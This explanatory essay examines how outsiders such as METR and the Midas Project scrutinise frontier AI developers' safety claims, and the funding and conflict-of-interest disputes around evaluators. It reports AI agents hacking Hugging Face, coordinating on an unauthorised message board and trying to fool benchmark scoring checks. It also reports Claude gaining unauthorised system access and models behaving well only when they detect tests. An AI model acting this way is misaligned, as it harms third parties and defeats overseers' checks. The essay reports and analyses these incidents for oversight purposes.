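A trusted panel with clearance can read the evidence withheld from the public. It could tell whether OpenAI's tasks were realistic or whether a company had ignored its most alarming result. But everyone else would have to trust the panel, and the evaluator METR faces the same difficulty when it must leave evidence out of a public review. If a developer or a security agency picks only people who share its outlook, the panel may miss the assumptions they all hold, which is the weakness Longino's norms were meant to correct. Including known doubters and letting them publish how far they disagree, without the dangerous details, would give outsiders something to judge.

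Researchers can also publish their methods and withhold the hazardous content. OpenAI did this, and critics were able to challenge its correction and its marking rule. Stand-in tasks allow more openness. Hong and colleagues could describe their tasks and the standard for success in each because the tasks only modelled the dangerous work. Critics may reply that the tasks modelled it poorly, but any biologist can join that argument.

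Preregistration, or publicly filing a study plan before starting, would have helped with the dispute over OpenAI's statistics because the company would have had to commit to a correction before it saw the scores. Hong and colleagues registered their trial in advance and filed their analysis plan before they learned who had used AI. They lowered the threshold for success in one task after the trial ended, but they still did not know which group each result came from, so they could not have chosen the new threshold to favour either group.

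A public register also makes it harder to hide an alarming result. If researchers register a trial and never report on it, outsiders can at least ask what happened. Outsiders have no such record of the tests a developer runs privately before releasing a model, unless the developer registers them too.

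## Can outsiders check a frontier developer's safety claims?

Most safety claims about frontier models rest on tests that the developer designs, runs and interprets. Outsiders who challenged such claims in 2026 had very different levels of access. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, had only public documents when it accused OpenAI of breaking a safety promise. METR, a non-profit evaluator, read a confidential report by Anthropic and disputed the argument in it. METR also sent investigators into OpenAI's offices after the company's AI agents broke into another company's systems.

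### The promise about GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, in early February 2026. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity in the company's Preparedness Framework, which sets out the safeguards OpenAI will apply as its models become more dangerous. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that the framework requires special safeguards to stop such models from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release.

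A company that broke such a promise used to risk little more than embarrassment. But California's SB 53, in force since January, requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, so the Midas Project was alleging a breach of the law.

OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. In the safety report it released with the model, the company said the extra safeguards are necessary only when high cybersecurity risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. OpenAI also conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had used the safety report to clarify it. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, who had also read the documents, wrote that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me". The Midas Project added that if the rules were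 unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release.

People don't need to understand machine learning to judge whether the framework makes the safeguards depend on autonomy. A lawyer can judge this at least as well as an engineer, and OpenAI's only advantage is knowing what it intended. The unclear wording may have been an honest mistake, but OpenAI clarified it when it released a model that depended on the clarification. A published promise does little to constrain a company if the company can decide what it means whenever a product is ready.

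Outsiders cannot determine by reading alone whether the model had long-range autonomy. OpenAI said that the model had not shown this ability in "proxy evaluations", which test something related, and that its internal experts agreed, but it admitted that it had no definitive test. The Midas Project answered that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026) also promoted the new model for "long-running tasks that involve research, tool use, and complex execution". Neither point proves that OpenAI was wrong, since a model may finish a long programming job and still be unable to carry out a plan of its own for weeks. But because OpenAI chose the proxies and its own staff interpreted them, the Midas Project could doubt the result but not check it.

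The California Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, but would not confirm or deny that it was investigating. When the article appeared on 10 February, the allegation had received a reply through the press but no official finding. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, called the apparent violation especially embarrassing because the law lets a company choose its own safety plan and change it when necessary. That freedom also limits watchdogs that rely on public documents, because they can hold a company only to what it has promised. A developer that expects close scrutiny may promise less.

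### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which the company published in August, it argued that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. The argument has several parts, and three of them matter most here:

- **Capability.** The models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", roughly the ability to do complex harmful work without anyone noticing.
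- **Alignment.** It is very unlikely that a model has severe misalignment that affects its behaviour everywhere and that Anthropic has failed to notice.
- **Safeguards.** Monitoring and other measures would probably prevent a catastrophe if a model had a known fault or one that appeared only in certain situations. For a hidden fault that appeared everywhere, Anthropic rated this only "somewhat likely".

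METR published its assessment in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk had probably been low in July, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They were much less reassured by alignment training or safeguards. But they called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

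The two organisations thus agreed about the models of July 2026 for different reasons. A model too weak to cause a catastrophe is safe even if its aims are bad, but that protection disappears as models improve. Reliable alignment or monitoring, by contrast, might carry over to the next model. If METR is right, Anthropic will need a new argument fairly soon, even if nothing goes wrong in the meantime.

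Jurkovic and colleagues also doubted that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. To see why this matters, suppose, with invented numbers, that a reviewer initially thinks there is a 10% chance that the risk is high. If the company's methods give a reassuring result 95% of the time when the risk is low and 70% of the time when it is high, a reassuring result lowers that chance only to about 8%. If they give a reassuring result only 10% of the time when the risk is high, the same result lowers it to about 1%. Anthropic's report lists several ways its methods could fail, including that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. A model that recognises a test may behave well only for that test.

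METR (2026) had reached a similar verdict in May, when it reviewed Anthropic's February report on the risk that its models would automate research and development. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used the model. METR found that the survey was too small and its answer options too coarse to reveal much about the risk, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the report's conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but accepted it because of later evidence, including METR's own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated research in any important field. METR expected Anthropic to revise the report, and published a second version of its review to match the expected changes.

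### What readers of the review could not see

For the October review, METR worked from the internal version of Anthropic's report and no other confidential material. Anthropic had given it more help in March, when METR reviewed an earlier report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, by showing it five passages missing from the public version and answering more than two dozen questions.

Based on some of the examples that Anthropic withheld from the public in August, Jurkovic and colleagues concluded that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The public report does acknowledge that the monitoring misses some of the work Anthropic's AI agents do, that there are simple ways to disable it, and that staff review about 50 flagged transcripts a week. It omits the specific weaknesses to keep them out of search engines and future models' training data. From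 METR's review, the public learned that the monitoring deserved less trust, without the weaknesses being exposed, but readers still could not tell how much less.

Outsiders could not test all the models themselves either. One of the two models central to Anthropic's argument appears in the public report only as "Model 2".

Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. According to Jurkovic and colleagues, it redacted nothing, and METR made minor changes after the company's comments but kept all its conclusions. The published review is harsh, which suggests that the veto did little to restrain the reviewers. But as with withheld biosecurity results, readers cannot know whether a company with a veto has blocked other reviews, though nothing suggests that Anthropic has.

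### METR's investigation at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on a cybersecurity benchmark broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to The Decoder, OpenAI reported that the agents had acted on their own to steal the benchmark's solutions. METR responded by calling on companies to log such incidents and let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones. It wanted investigators to examine the motives behind the behaviour and how training and deployment had produced them.

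OpenAI then let three people investigate: Ajeya Cotra and Hjalmar Wijk of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, who worked under contract to METR. According to METR's report, they spent six days on OpenAI's premises and METR took no payment. They had planned to spend two days there, but OpenAI invited them back twice after the first data proved inadequate.

The investigators focused on 7 to 13 July, a period OpenAI had defined (Greenblatt, 2026). They did not examine earlier incidents during training, a later episode in which agents compromised OpenAI's own infrastructure, or the company's investigation and planned remedies. They could describe what the agents did and said that week but were poorly placed to find out how training had produced the behaviour, which METR had considered a central question.

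METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) nevertheless established that about 1,200 agents, each working separately on its own task, had found and used a message board that nobody at OpenAI had authorised. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that their main aim was to learn how the benchmark was scored, not to steal the answers. According to Greenblatt, the agents found a general way to cheat within four hours, then spent days trying to make the scoring system accept it.

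This added detail and also changed the explanation. If the agents had attacked Hugging Face only to get the answers, OpenAI could have removed the incentive by storing the answers more securely. Agents that already have the answers and try to deceive whatever checks their work are a more serious problem, because developers rely on those checks to find out what agents are doing.

OpenAI had also published a technical report. In *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote that it mostly confirmed what people already knew and left the most important questions unanswered. He found METR's report far more revealing. Mowshowitz often warns about the dangers of AI and says the incident matched such predictions, so he was a receptive reader. But his comparison is easy to check because both reports are public.

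A longer visit would not have ended the investigators' dependence on OpenAI. They could not question or experiment with the main model involved because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. OpenAI said that its own researchers could not use it either. The agents had also exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, too many for three people to read in six days, so the investigators used OpenAI's models to analyse them. The computing would have cost about $400,000 at the company's normal prices. The model they used most had played a small part in the incident. One of its summaries did not make clear that an agent had acted deceptively, and the investigators noticed only because they checked. They found no sign that the model had lied to them, but outsiders who must use the developer's own system to read the evidence are still partly under the developer's control.

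### Who controlled each challenge

The table compares the terms on which these outsiders worked.

| | Midas Project on OpenAI | METR's review of Anthropic | METR's investigation at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the question? | The Midas Project | Anthropic made the claim and METR judged its argument | OpenAI set the period to study |
| Who controlled the evidence? | OpenAI, apart from what it had published | Anthropic | OpenAI |
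| Who could publish? | The Midas Project, without permission | METR, unless Anthropic used its veto | METR, subject to OpenAI's redactions |
| Did the developer have to answer? | Only to the state, if it investigated | The stated terms did not require it | The stated terms did not require it |

The outside groups with more access had less freedom. The Midas Project knew least about the model, but it could ask any question, publish at any time and appeal to an official who could seek fines. METR saw far more, but only within limits the companies set. Longpre and Appel had observed the same tradeoff among evaluators in general.

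None of these outsiders could force a developer to reply. OpenAI answered the Midas Project when a journalist was writing about a possible violation of the law, and Anthropic was expected to correct its February report after criticism from a reviewer it had chosen to work with. METR could also take what it had learned to senators, who can ask OpenAI questions that METR had no right to pursue. Its president testified about the incident to a US Senate subcommittee in September (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*).

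The Midas Project had one advantage over METR because it was checking a fairly definite promise. A framework either requires a safeguard for a certain kind of model or it doesn't, even if people argue over the wording. The claim that catastrophic risk is "low" is much harder to test. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that companies do not yet make structured, standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or refute. Researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control, and good scores on alignment tests may only mean that training taught the model to do well on them.

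Cotra thinks it is premature to talk about "auditing" safety, and wants companies to publish their evidence so that a wider group can work out what good evidence looks like. An accountant can audit a company in private because accountants have agreed on what the figures mean. AI safety has no such common standard, so a private review leaves the public with only one group's judgement. Cotra gives her own views in the essay, but she works at METR, so she is in effect asking readers not to rely too heavily on organisations like her own.

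### Developers' reasons for limiting access

Security is the best reason to withhold evidence from the public. In its pilot risk report, Anthropic (2025) said it had removed text that would directly increase the risk of misuse. Its later decision to hide the weaknesses in its monitoring has a similar justification, and a future model might also learn from a published description how to avoid being caught. These are reasons to keep the details from the public and from models, but not from a trusted reviewer. Anthropic accepted this in 2025, when it showed METR everything it had removed and asked METR to comment on whether the redactions were appropriate.

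Trade secrets were the other reason Anthropic gave in 2025. The company said it would remove commercially sensitive information if the public benefit did not justify revealing it. This reason became much more important after Anthropic gave METR greater access in October 2026. Six METR staff received company computers, a place to work, and almost the same access to internal tools and systems as the company's own risk team. Anthropic gave up any veto over publication of the staff's risk analysis, according to Akinai Kanehiro (2026) of the Japanese news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun. The company kept the right to redact non-public information.

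METR used this access to examine how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models had been low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. This disagreement is more pointed than the one in October, which was mostly about the strength of the evidence. Anthropic set the threshold itself, and an outsider with only the public report would have struggled to show that the models might have crossed it.

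Readers could not follow much of the reasoning, however. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential details that might help its rivals move faster. There is a safety argument for this, since helping rivals build more powerful systems faster could increase the danger. But withholding the details also serves Anthropic's commercial interests, and an outsider cannot tell which motive decided a particular redaction. METR could disclose that redactions had been made and whether they mattered to its findings, and it listed the important kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss. This is better than no disclosure, but a critic who thinks METR misjudged the evidence has almost nothing with which to show it.

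Developers may also fear that outsiders will misread what they see. METR lends this fear some support by saying that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Journalists can make mistakes with good data, as ProPublica did with its likelihood ratios. But METR says Anthropic's own researchers were also very uncertain how to interpret the redacted evidence, so keeping outsiders away would not have produced a reliable reading. Outside access also helps catch mistakes, as it did with ProPublica's data and with the miscounted answer in Anthropic's February survey.

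Preparing for an outside review can sometimes reveal a problem before the reviewer reads anything. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of security tests for cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The company found three and disclosed them in July. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, staff discovered a set that the search had missed, and found a fourth incident in it. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. This wider search is more reassuring than the original one, but its result depends partly on the system under investigation, because Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that the first stage had flagged.

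## Do money and interests disqualify a speaker?

Pip White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, accepted in a letter to a House of Commons committee that the company's redactions make METR's report on its research hard for others to verify. Readers therefore have to decide how far to trust METR. Since September, critics have argued against trusting it because of who funds it and who its staff know.

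### How a novice can choose between experts

The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a novice, who has no confident opinions on a subject, can reasonably choose between two experts who disagree. Goldman listed five kinds of evidence:

1. The arguments each expert gives, and how well each answers the other.
2. How many other experts agree with each of them.
3. What other experts think of their competence, including their degrees and posts.
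4. Their interests and biases.
5. Their track records.

A novice usually can't tell whether an expert's technical premises are true, but may notice that one expert answers every objection while the other leaves them unanswered. Goldman treats this as a modest sign of greater expertise, but warns that a quick, polished speaker may just have had more practice.

Goldman thought track records might be the best evidence for judging experts. Few people can work out whether an eclipse will be visible from Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there that day can see whether the forecast was right. Nobody can usefully check a forecast of human extinction that way, but the 2025 laboratory trial showed that specialists and forecasters had overestimated how well its novices would do.

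Agreement among experts counts only if they reached their views with some independence. Suppose expert X supports a claim and expert Y agrees. According to Goldman's analysis, Y's agreement multiplies the odds that the claim is true by

P(Y agrees, given that X does and the claim is true) / P(Y agrees, given that X does and the claim is false).

If a second speaker is just as likely to agree with the first when the first is wrong, the agreement adds no evidence. If, to use invented numbers, an evaluator would warn of a danger 80% of the time when it is real and 20% of the time when it is not, one warning raises the chance that the danger is real to 80% for a listener who starts at even odds. A warning from a second evaluator, equally accurate and working independently, raises it to 94%, but if the second evaluator merely repeats the first warning, the chance stays at 80%. So when several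 safety groups share funders, staff and assumptions, their agreement may be weaker evidence than their number suggests. The same is true of a thousand hostile posts that repeat one allegation.

### When a conflict of interest is evidence

Goldman argues that a novice choosing between two experts may put more trust in the unbiased one if there is excellent evidence that the other is biased, no such evidence against the unbiased one, and no other basis for choosing. The biased expert need not be lying. Someone whom lawyers regularly hire as a defence witness has a reason to give strong testimony every time, because future work depends on it, but may still believe that testimony.

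The effect can be large. Goldman cites a 1999 study by Friedberg and colleagues of economic analyses of new cancer drugs. The study found unfavourable conclusions about the drug in 38% of the analyses sponsored by non-profits and 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. The companies' analysts may have bent their results, or the companies may have paid only for analyses of drugs they expected to look good, or kept disappointing analyses out of print. In any of these cases, a reader has reason to discount the favourable analyses. The figures come from one field in the 1990s, so they cannot establish how far to discount research on AI. But they suggest that company-funded analysts rarely reach unfavourable conclusions, so those conclusions deserve extra attention.

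Interests matter most when listeners have to take the speaker's word. Alexandra Chouldechova's formula about false positive rates would be correct whoever paid for it, and phrenology's critics were right about skulls even though they had professional interests at stake. An objector who brings up funding in reply to a proof, or to data anyone can examine, has avoided the argument. Interests matter more for METR's redacted findings, because readers have little to rely on besides METR's word.

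A conflict of interest gives listeners a reason to doubt claims that would benefit the speaker, but some reason to believe claims that go against the speaker's interests. It helps a novice choose between the speaker and a rival only if the rival has fewer conflicts, which is often untrue in disputes over AI.

Even a serious conflict of interest lowers only how much people should believe a speaker without further evidence, and the speaker's claims must still be answered. A judge, for example, has to rule on a defence lawyer's objections even though the lawyer is paid to argue for one side.

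### OpenAI's subpoenas

In 2025 Elon Musk, who owned a competing AI company, was suing OpenAI over its original non-profit mission and its governance. OpenAI used the case to subpoena documents from non-profits that had criticised it. One was Encode, which had three full-time employees and had supported California's AI safety bill, SB 53, and objected to OpenAI's restructuring. In *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law*, the *Fortune* reporter Sharon Goldman (2025) describes how a sheriff's deputy delivered a subpoena to Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, as he and his wife were sitting down to dinner.

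Calvin said that OpenAI had asked for all his private communications about SB 53, and that it was using the lawsuit as a pretext to intimidate its critics. OpenAI also subpoenaed Tyler Johnston and his organisation, the Midas Project. Johnston said he would happily have told OpenAI that Musk did not fund him, but that it had in effect asked for a list of every journalist, congressional office, former employee and member of the public his group had spoken to about the restructuring.

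Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that subpoenas are a standard way to gather information in a lawsuit. Encode had filed a brief that supported some of Musk's arguments, and Kwon said its funding was not "fully disclosed". OpenAI wanted to know whether Encode was working with anyone who had a commercial interest in harming the company. Encode refused to hand over any documents and said Musk did not fund it. By October, according to Calvin, OpenAI had not responded.

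OpenAI had a fair question about the brief, since a court would want to know if one party was secretly paying an outside group to support it. But Musk's money would not have made Encode's arguments about SB 53 any worse, because legislators could read the bill and judge those arguments for themselves. An interest in funding alone also does not easily explain how broad the demands reportedly were. A group can disclose its donors without naming every journalist it has talked to, and people may stop talking to a group if they expect a company to get their names. Sharon Goldman cites earlier reporting that OpenAI had offered little evidence for its suspicion.

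In TechCrunch's *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates*, Brendan Steinhauser, who runs another AI safety non-profit, said OpenAI wanted to silence its critics and deter others. He added that many people in AI safety also criticise Musk's company, which counts against the idea that Musk directs them. But Steinhauser is an ally of the groups concerned, so his criticism of OpenAI's method is less persuasive than that of Joshua Achiam, then the company's head of mission alignment. Achiam shared OpenAI's suspicion of Musk, but he wrote that "this doesn't seem great" and that he might be risking his career by saying so.

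### Coxon's resignation

The next large dispute about motives began on 8 September 2026, when Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He wrote that people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and added, "This is not a marketing stunt." Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reported that Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's alignment science lead, replied that Coxon was right and that the company did not yet have a plan.

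Coxon was anticipating the common objection that warnings about AI are advertising. Software that might end humanity must be very powerful, so a frightening warning may attract investors and customers. Coxon's finances make this a poor explanation of his own warning. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before he would have gained any shares in the company. He still held equity in his previous employer, OpenAI. That gives him a financial interest, but it is unclear whether his warning would help or harm it, since the warning might hurt the whole industry or only Anthropic.

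The advertising theory fits executives better, because they profit when investors think their products are powerful. It fits Hubinger's reply less well, since few companies attract customers by admitting they have no plan. But Anthropic has a reputation for caution, which even an alarming admission may strengthen. So we can't conclude much from motive alone. Coxon told Mills that models detect when people are testing them, and anyone with enough access can investigate this claim, whatever Coxon hoped to gain. He also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, which someone trying only to damage the company would probably have left out.

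*Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, by the AI developer Ben Goertzel (2026), made a better case against Coxon. Goertzel argued that Coxon, who seemed to be a programmer alarmed by his own work, had belonged to the effective altruism movement before he worked on a frontier model. Effective altruists look for the most effective ways to do good, and many of them consider AI a leading threat to humanity's future. In 2021 Coxon was a fellow at Newspeak House, a London college that had reportedly received money from the movement's funds. In 2022, according to a research group's reading of tax filings, he received a $20,159 scholarship from Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Goertzel conceded that the exact figure is "online gossip".

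If Goertzel is right, listeners should treat Coxon's alarm more as a belief he brought to the companies than as something he discovered there. Alvin Goldman's analysis of agreement suggests that someone who joined a company already expecting catastrophe adds less independent support to that view. Holding that belief beforehand doesn't make Coxon's account of daily work there false, and Goertzel accepts that he is technically competent, with three years of experience training models at OpenAI.

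Coxon's post had 173 million views within about two weeks. Fortune (2026) attributes this partly to timing. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton gave a similar warning in May 2023, but there was no public backlash against AI then for it to build on. The size of Coxon's audience therefore reflects what people were ready to hear in 2026 at least as much as the strength of Coxon's evidence.

### The case against the evaluators

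The attention soon spread from Coxon to organisations that warn about AI or test it. The strongest criticism of them is that their funding is concentrated. Good Ventures supplies much of the money that Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, distributes to AI safety work, and Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving funds Redwood Research, which helped investigate OpenAI's agents. Coefficient's chief executive expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI list their shares. Only part of that would go to AI safety, but Stan reasonably concludes that the budget for independent scrutiny of AI companies increasingly depends on how much those companies are worth.

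The commentator Kevin Bass (2026) went much further. He claimed that Good Ventures' Anthropic shares had grown from $500 million to more than $7.7 billion in about 16 months, and that METR was therefore "on Anthropic's payroll". METR denies taking money from AI companies and says on its website that it cannot accept donations from employees of frontier AI companies. The donors it names there do not include Coefficient Giving, but they do include Longview Philanthropy, which belongs to the same movement.

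Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, describes a less direct connection. METR grew out of an organisation that Coefficient had funded, and its recent income included $10 million from a RAND programme that Coefficient also funded. Gyges suspects Coefficient always meant the money for METR but admits having no proof.

The personal ties are easier to establish. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Holden Karnofsky, who used to run Coefficient Giving, works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit. The companies METR assesses also give it large amounts of free computing credit, which it uses for testing and research and would have trouble replacing.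 Anthropic can end METR's access altogether. With about 35 employees, METR might struggle to check a company of thousands even if it had no conflicts of interest.

In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) found similar ties among the twelve members of the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators. The chief executive of one member, Guidelight, had previously worked at OpenAI, at a university research centre with funding from effective altruists, and at Longview Philanthropy. Bak-Coleman asks how people would react if oil companies' investors funded the organisations that assessed oil companies. His test, taken from METR's own policy, is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would trust the assessment materially less. Many probably would. Bak-Coleman also dismisses the idea that AI is about to destroy humanity as a crank claim, so he is not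 trying to make evaluators more alarming.

These ties mostly give METR a reason to go easy on Anthropic. METR went against that incentive when it called Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate", so the ties are a weak reason to doubt that criticism. They are a stronger reason to be careful about METR's agreement that the risk was low.

Bass, however, accuses the same network of exaggerating danger, on the theory that alarm makes Anthropic's models look powerful and leads to regulation that suits the company. On this account, METR's findings benefit the investment whether they are reassuring or alarming. To justify ignoring METR entirely, Bass would have to show that its findings don't depend on the facts, which a list of donors can't do.

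Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) objects that the people who define the danger could also become its official judges, and could gain influence over which systems anyone may build or release. Large developers can also afford inspections more easily than small ones. But whether a rule favours established companies depends on what it requires. SB 53 applies to large developers, and OpenAI urged the governor to treat companies as compliant if they had signed certain federal or international agreements. According to Calvin, this could have exempted OpenAI from key requirements. OpenAI would have had little reason to ask for this if it had expected the law to protect it from competition.

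The same article also criticizes METR's chief executive for having supported open borders. Unlike the question about referees, that position is irrelevant to whether METR measures AI systems accurately.

### Johnston's study of the backlash

Defenders of the safety groups replied that their opponents had powerful funders too. Johnston wanted to know whether the backlash was sincere scepticism about wealthy donors or a coordinated industry campaign. Using AI tools, he ran keyword searches that collected more than 10,000 posts from X and identified dozens of accounts. He sorted their posts into nine lines of attack, including calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", associating AI safety with the political left, criticising METR, and arguing that existing liability law makes new regulation unnecessary.

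Each line of attack existed before Coxon resigned and surged immediately afterwards. Johnston found that an overlapping group of accounts produced and amplified much of the material. These accounts had ties to the White House, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and advocacy groups including the industry-affiliated Leading the Future. Some of the most active commentators had no known industry ties, and a few were on the left and dismissed safety fears as industry hype.

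The study is good evidence that people with a financial or political interest in light regulation took a large part in the backlash. It is weaker evidence that they coordinated, because people with similar opinions may all respond to the same event. There were two such events that month, one of them an essay by Anthropic's chief executive that proposed METR as an evaluator. Johnston searched for attacks on safety groups, and a similar search for posts in favour of those groups might have found just as many accounts with wealthy backers. He concedes that many well-funded groups are trying to publicise AI risk, and that any powerful interest group deserves scepticism.

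Johnston has interests of his own. He founded the Midas Project, and OpenAI had subpoenaed him a year earlier. These are reasons to check how he chose his keywords and classified the posts. Someone who distrusts him could run a new search, which is easier than checking METR's redacted evidence.

Each side used much the same argument. OpenAI suspected that Musk was behind Encode, Bass suspected that Anthropic's investors were behind METR, and Johnston suspected that other investors were behind much of the criticism of METR. If a connection to money were enough to disqualify a speaker, hardly anyone who works on AI full time could take part.

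AI ethics researchers employed by technology companies are in the same position. Timnit Gebru's dismissal from Google illustrates a kind of influence that is hard to detect from published work. Readers can see that a paper's authors work for a company, but not which papers the company persuaded its staff to withdraw. A count of favourable and unfavourable papers would also miss the withdrawn ones.

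### What disclosure could achieve

Disclosure would at least replace some of the guesswork. Bass and Gyges both had to infer how much METR depends on Coefficient Giving from chains of grants. If evaluators published the share of their income from each large donor and that donor's holdings in AI companies, readers could distinguish a $20,159 scholarship from a $36 million grant and see when several apparently separate evaluators relied on the same fortune. The same rule should apply to political groups that oppose regulation, since Johnston says at least one in his study hides its donors.

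Evaluators have begun to write such rules, but the rules have gaps. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, examines AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for independent evaluations. By his reading, its check on employment doesn't cover recent jobs, past consulting or pending job offers, and its donors may have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. The standard requires evaluators to disclose when a competitor owns part of them, but does not expressly forbid a competitor from controlling them. He imagines an evaluator whose sister works at the company he is assessing and offers him a job there at four times his salary.

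Disclosure works badly for one of the pressures Bak-Coleman describes, the hope of future access, because an evaluator who softens a report to get another invitation has no payment or contract to declare. A company might reduce this pressure by giving up its power to end an evaluator's access early. Disclosure can also do harm when critics must reveal more than their funding, as the subpoenas showed. A public rule requiring disclosure of large donors but not correspondence would have answered OpenAI's question about Musk without exposing anyone's contacts.

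Declaring a conflict of interest does not remove it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess. This goes further than disclosure, but does not settle whether their donors may hold shares. Anthropic also said it was working with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting company Accenture, and had begun talks with Hugging Face. Agreement among evaluators with such different backgrounds would be better evidence than agreement among evaluators from the same circle, but Anthropic is still choosing them all.

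## Do warnings of catastrophe crowd out reports of present harm?

Other critics of AI safety groups, less concerned with who funds them, argue that talk of human extinction takes attention, money and political effort away from people already harmed by AI systems. If so, a tenant rejected by a biased screening program could be ignored even though nobody disputes the complaint, because officials and journalists are busy with a danger that sounds bigger.

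### The open letters of 2023

This argument was several years old when it became a public quarrel in March 2023. The Future of Life Institute's open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. By early May, 27,565 people had signed it, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk. The signatories asked whether humanity should risk losing control of its civilisation to "nonhuman minds", and whether it should let machines spread propaganda and take over fulfilling jobs. They wanted new regulators, outside audits, watermarks on synthetic media and liability for harm, but did not mention discrimination.

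The letter's first footnote lists research on the dangers of AI, starting with *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, the paper on language models that Google had wanted Timnit Gebru to withdraw. Gebru and three of her co-authors, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, replied on 31 March. According to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, they agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, including watermarks, which they had proposed in 2021, but said that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these recommendations. In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published on the website of DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, they attribute the harms to "the acts of people and corporations" and ask regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices.

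The four said they expected such a letter from a "longtermist" organisation, one that gives great weight to the far future, but were dismayed that so many computing professionals supported it (quoted in Axbom, 2023). Mitchell told Reuters that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have" (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*). The signatories had cited the four as authorities on the risks of AI while setting priorities that the four rejected.

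Seven months later the British government held its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. On 30 October, two days before it opened, more than 100 organisations, experts and campaigners wrote to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak. Connected by Data, the Open Rights Group and the Trades Union Congress, which represents British unions, coordinated the letter (Cantwell-Corn, 2023, *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”*). Amnesty International, Mozilla and the American union federation AFL-CIO also signed.

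The signatories complained that the summit concentrated on speculation about "remote" existential risks when people were already being dismissed by algorithms or treated unfairly over loans because of their postcode. They also said that the government had marginalised the workers and communities most affected by AI, while the companies that build frontier systems helped to shape the rules. The governments' final declaration partly addressed the first complaint, since it was not limited to frontier risks. It did not address the second, because governments can discuss harms to workers without including unions in the discussion.

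### The case on each side

Roytburg and Miller call the main objection the distraction argument. Researchers, funders and officials have limited time and money, and if an uncertain catastrophe always comes first, people suffering now may wait indefinitely. The evidence for present harm is also stronger. In a Scientific American opinion essay, Alex Hanna and Emily Bender urged policymakers to rely on solid research into harms such as the disempowerment of poor people and heavier policing of Black and Indigenous families.

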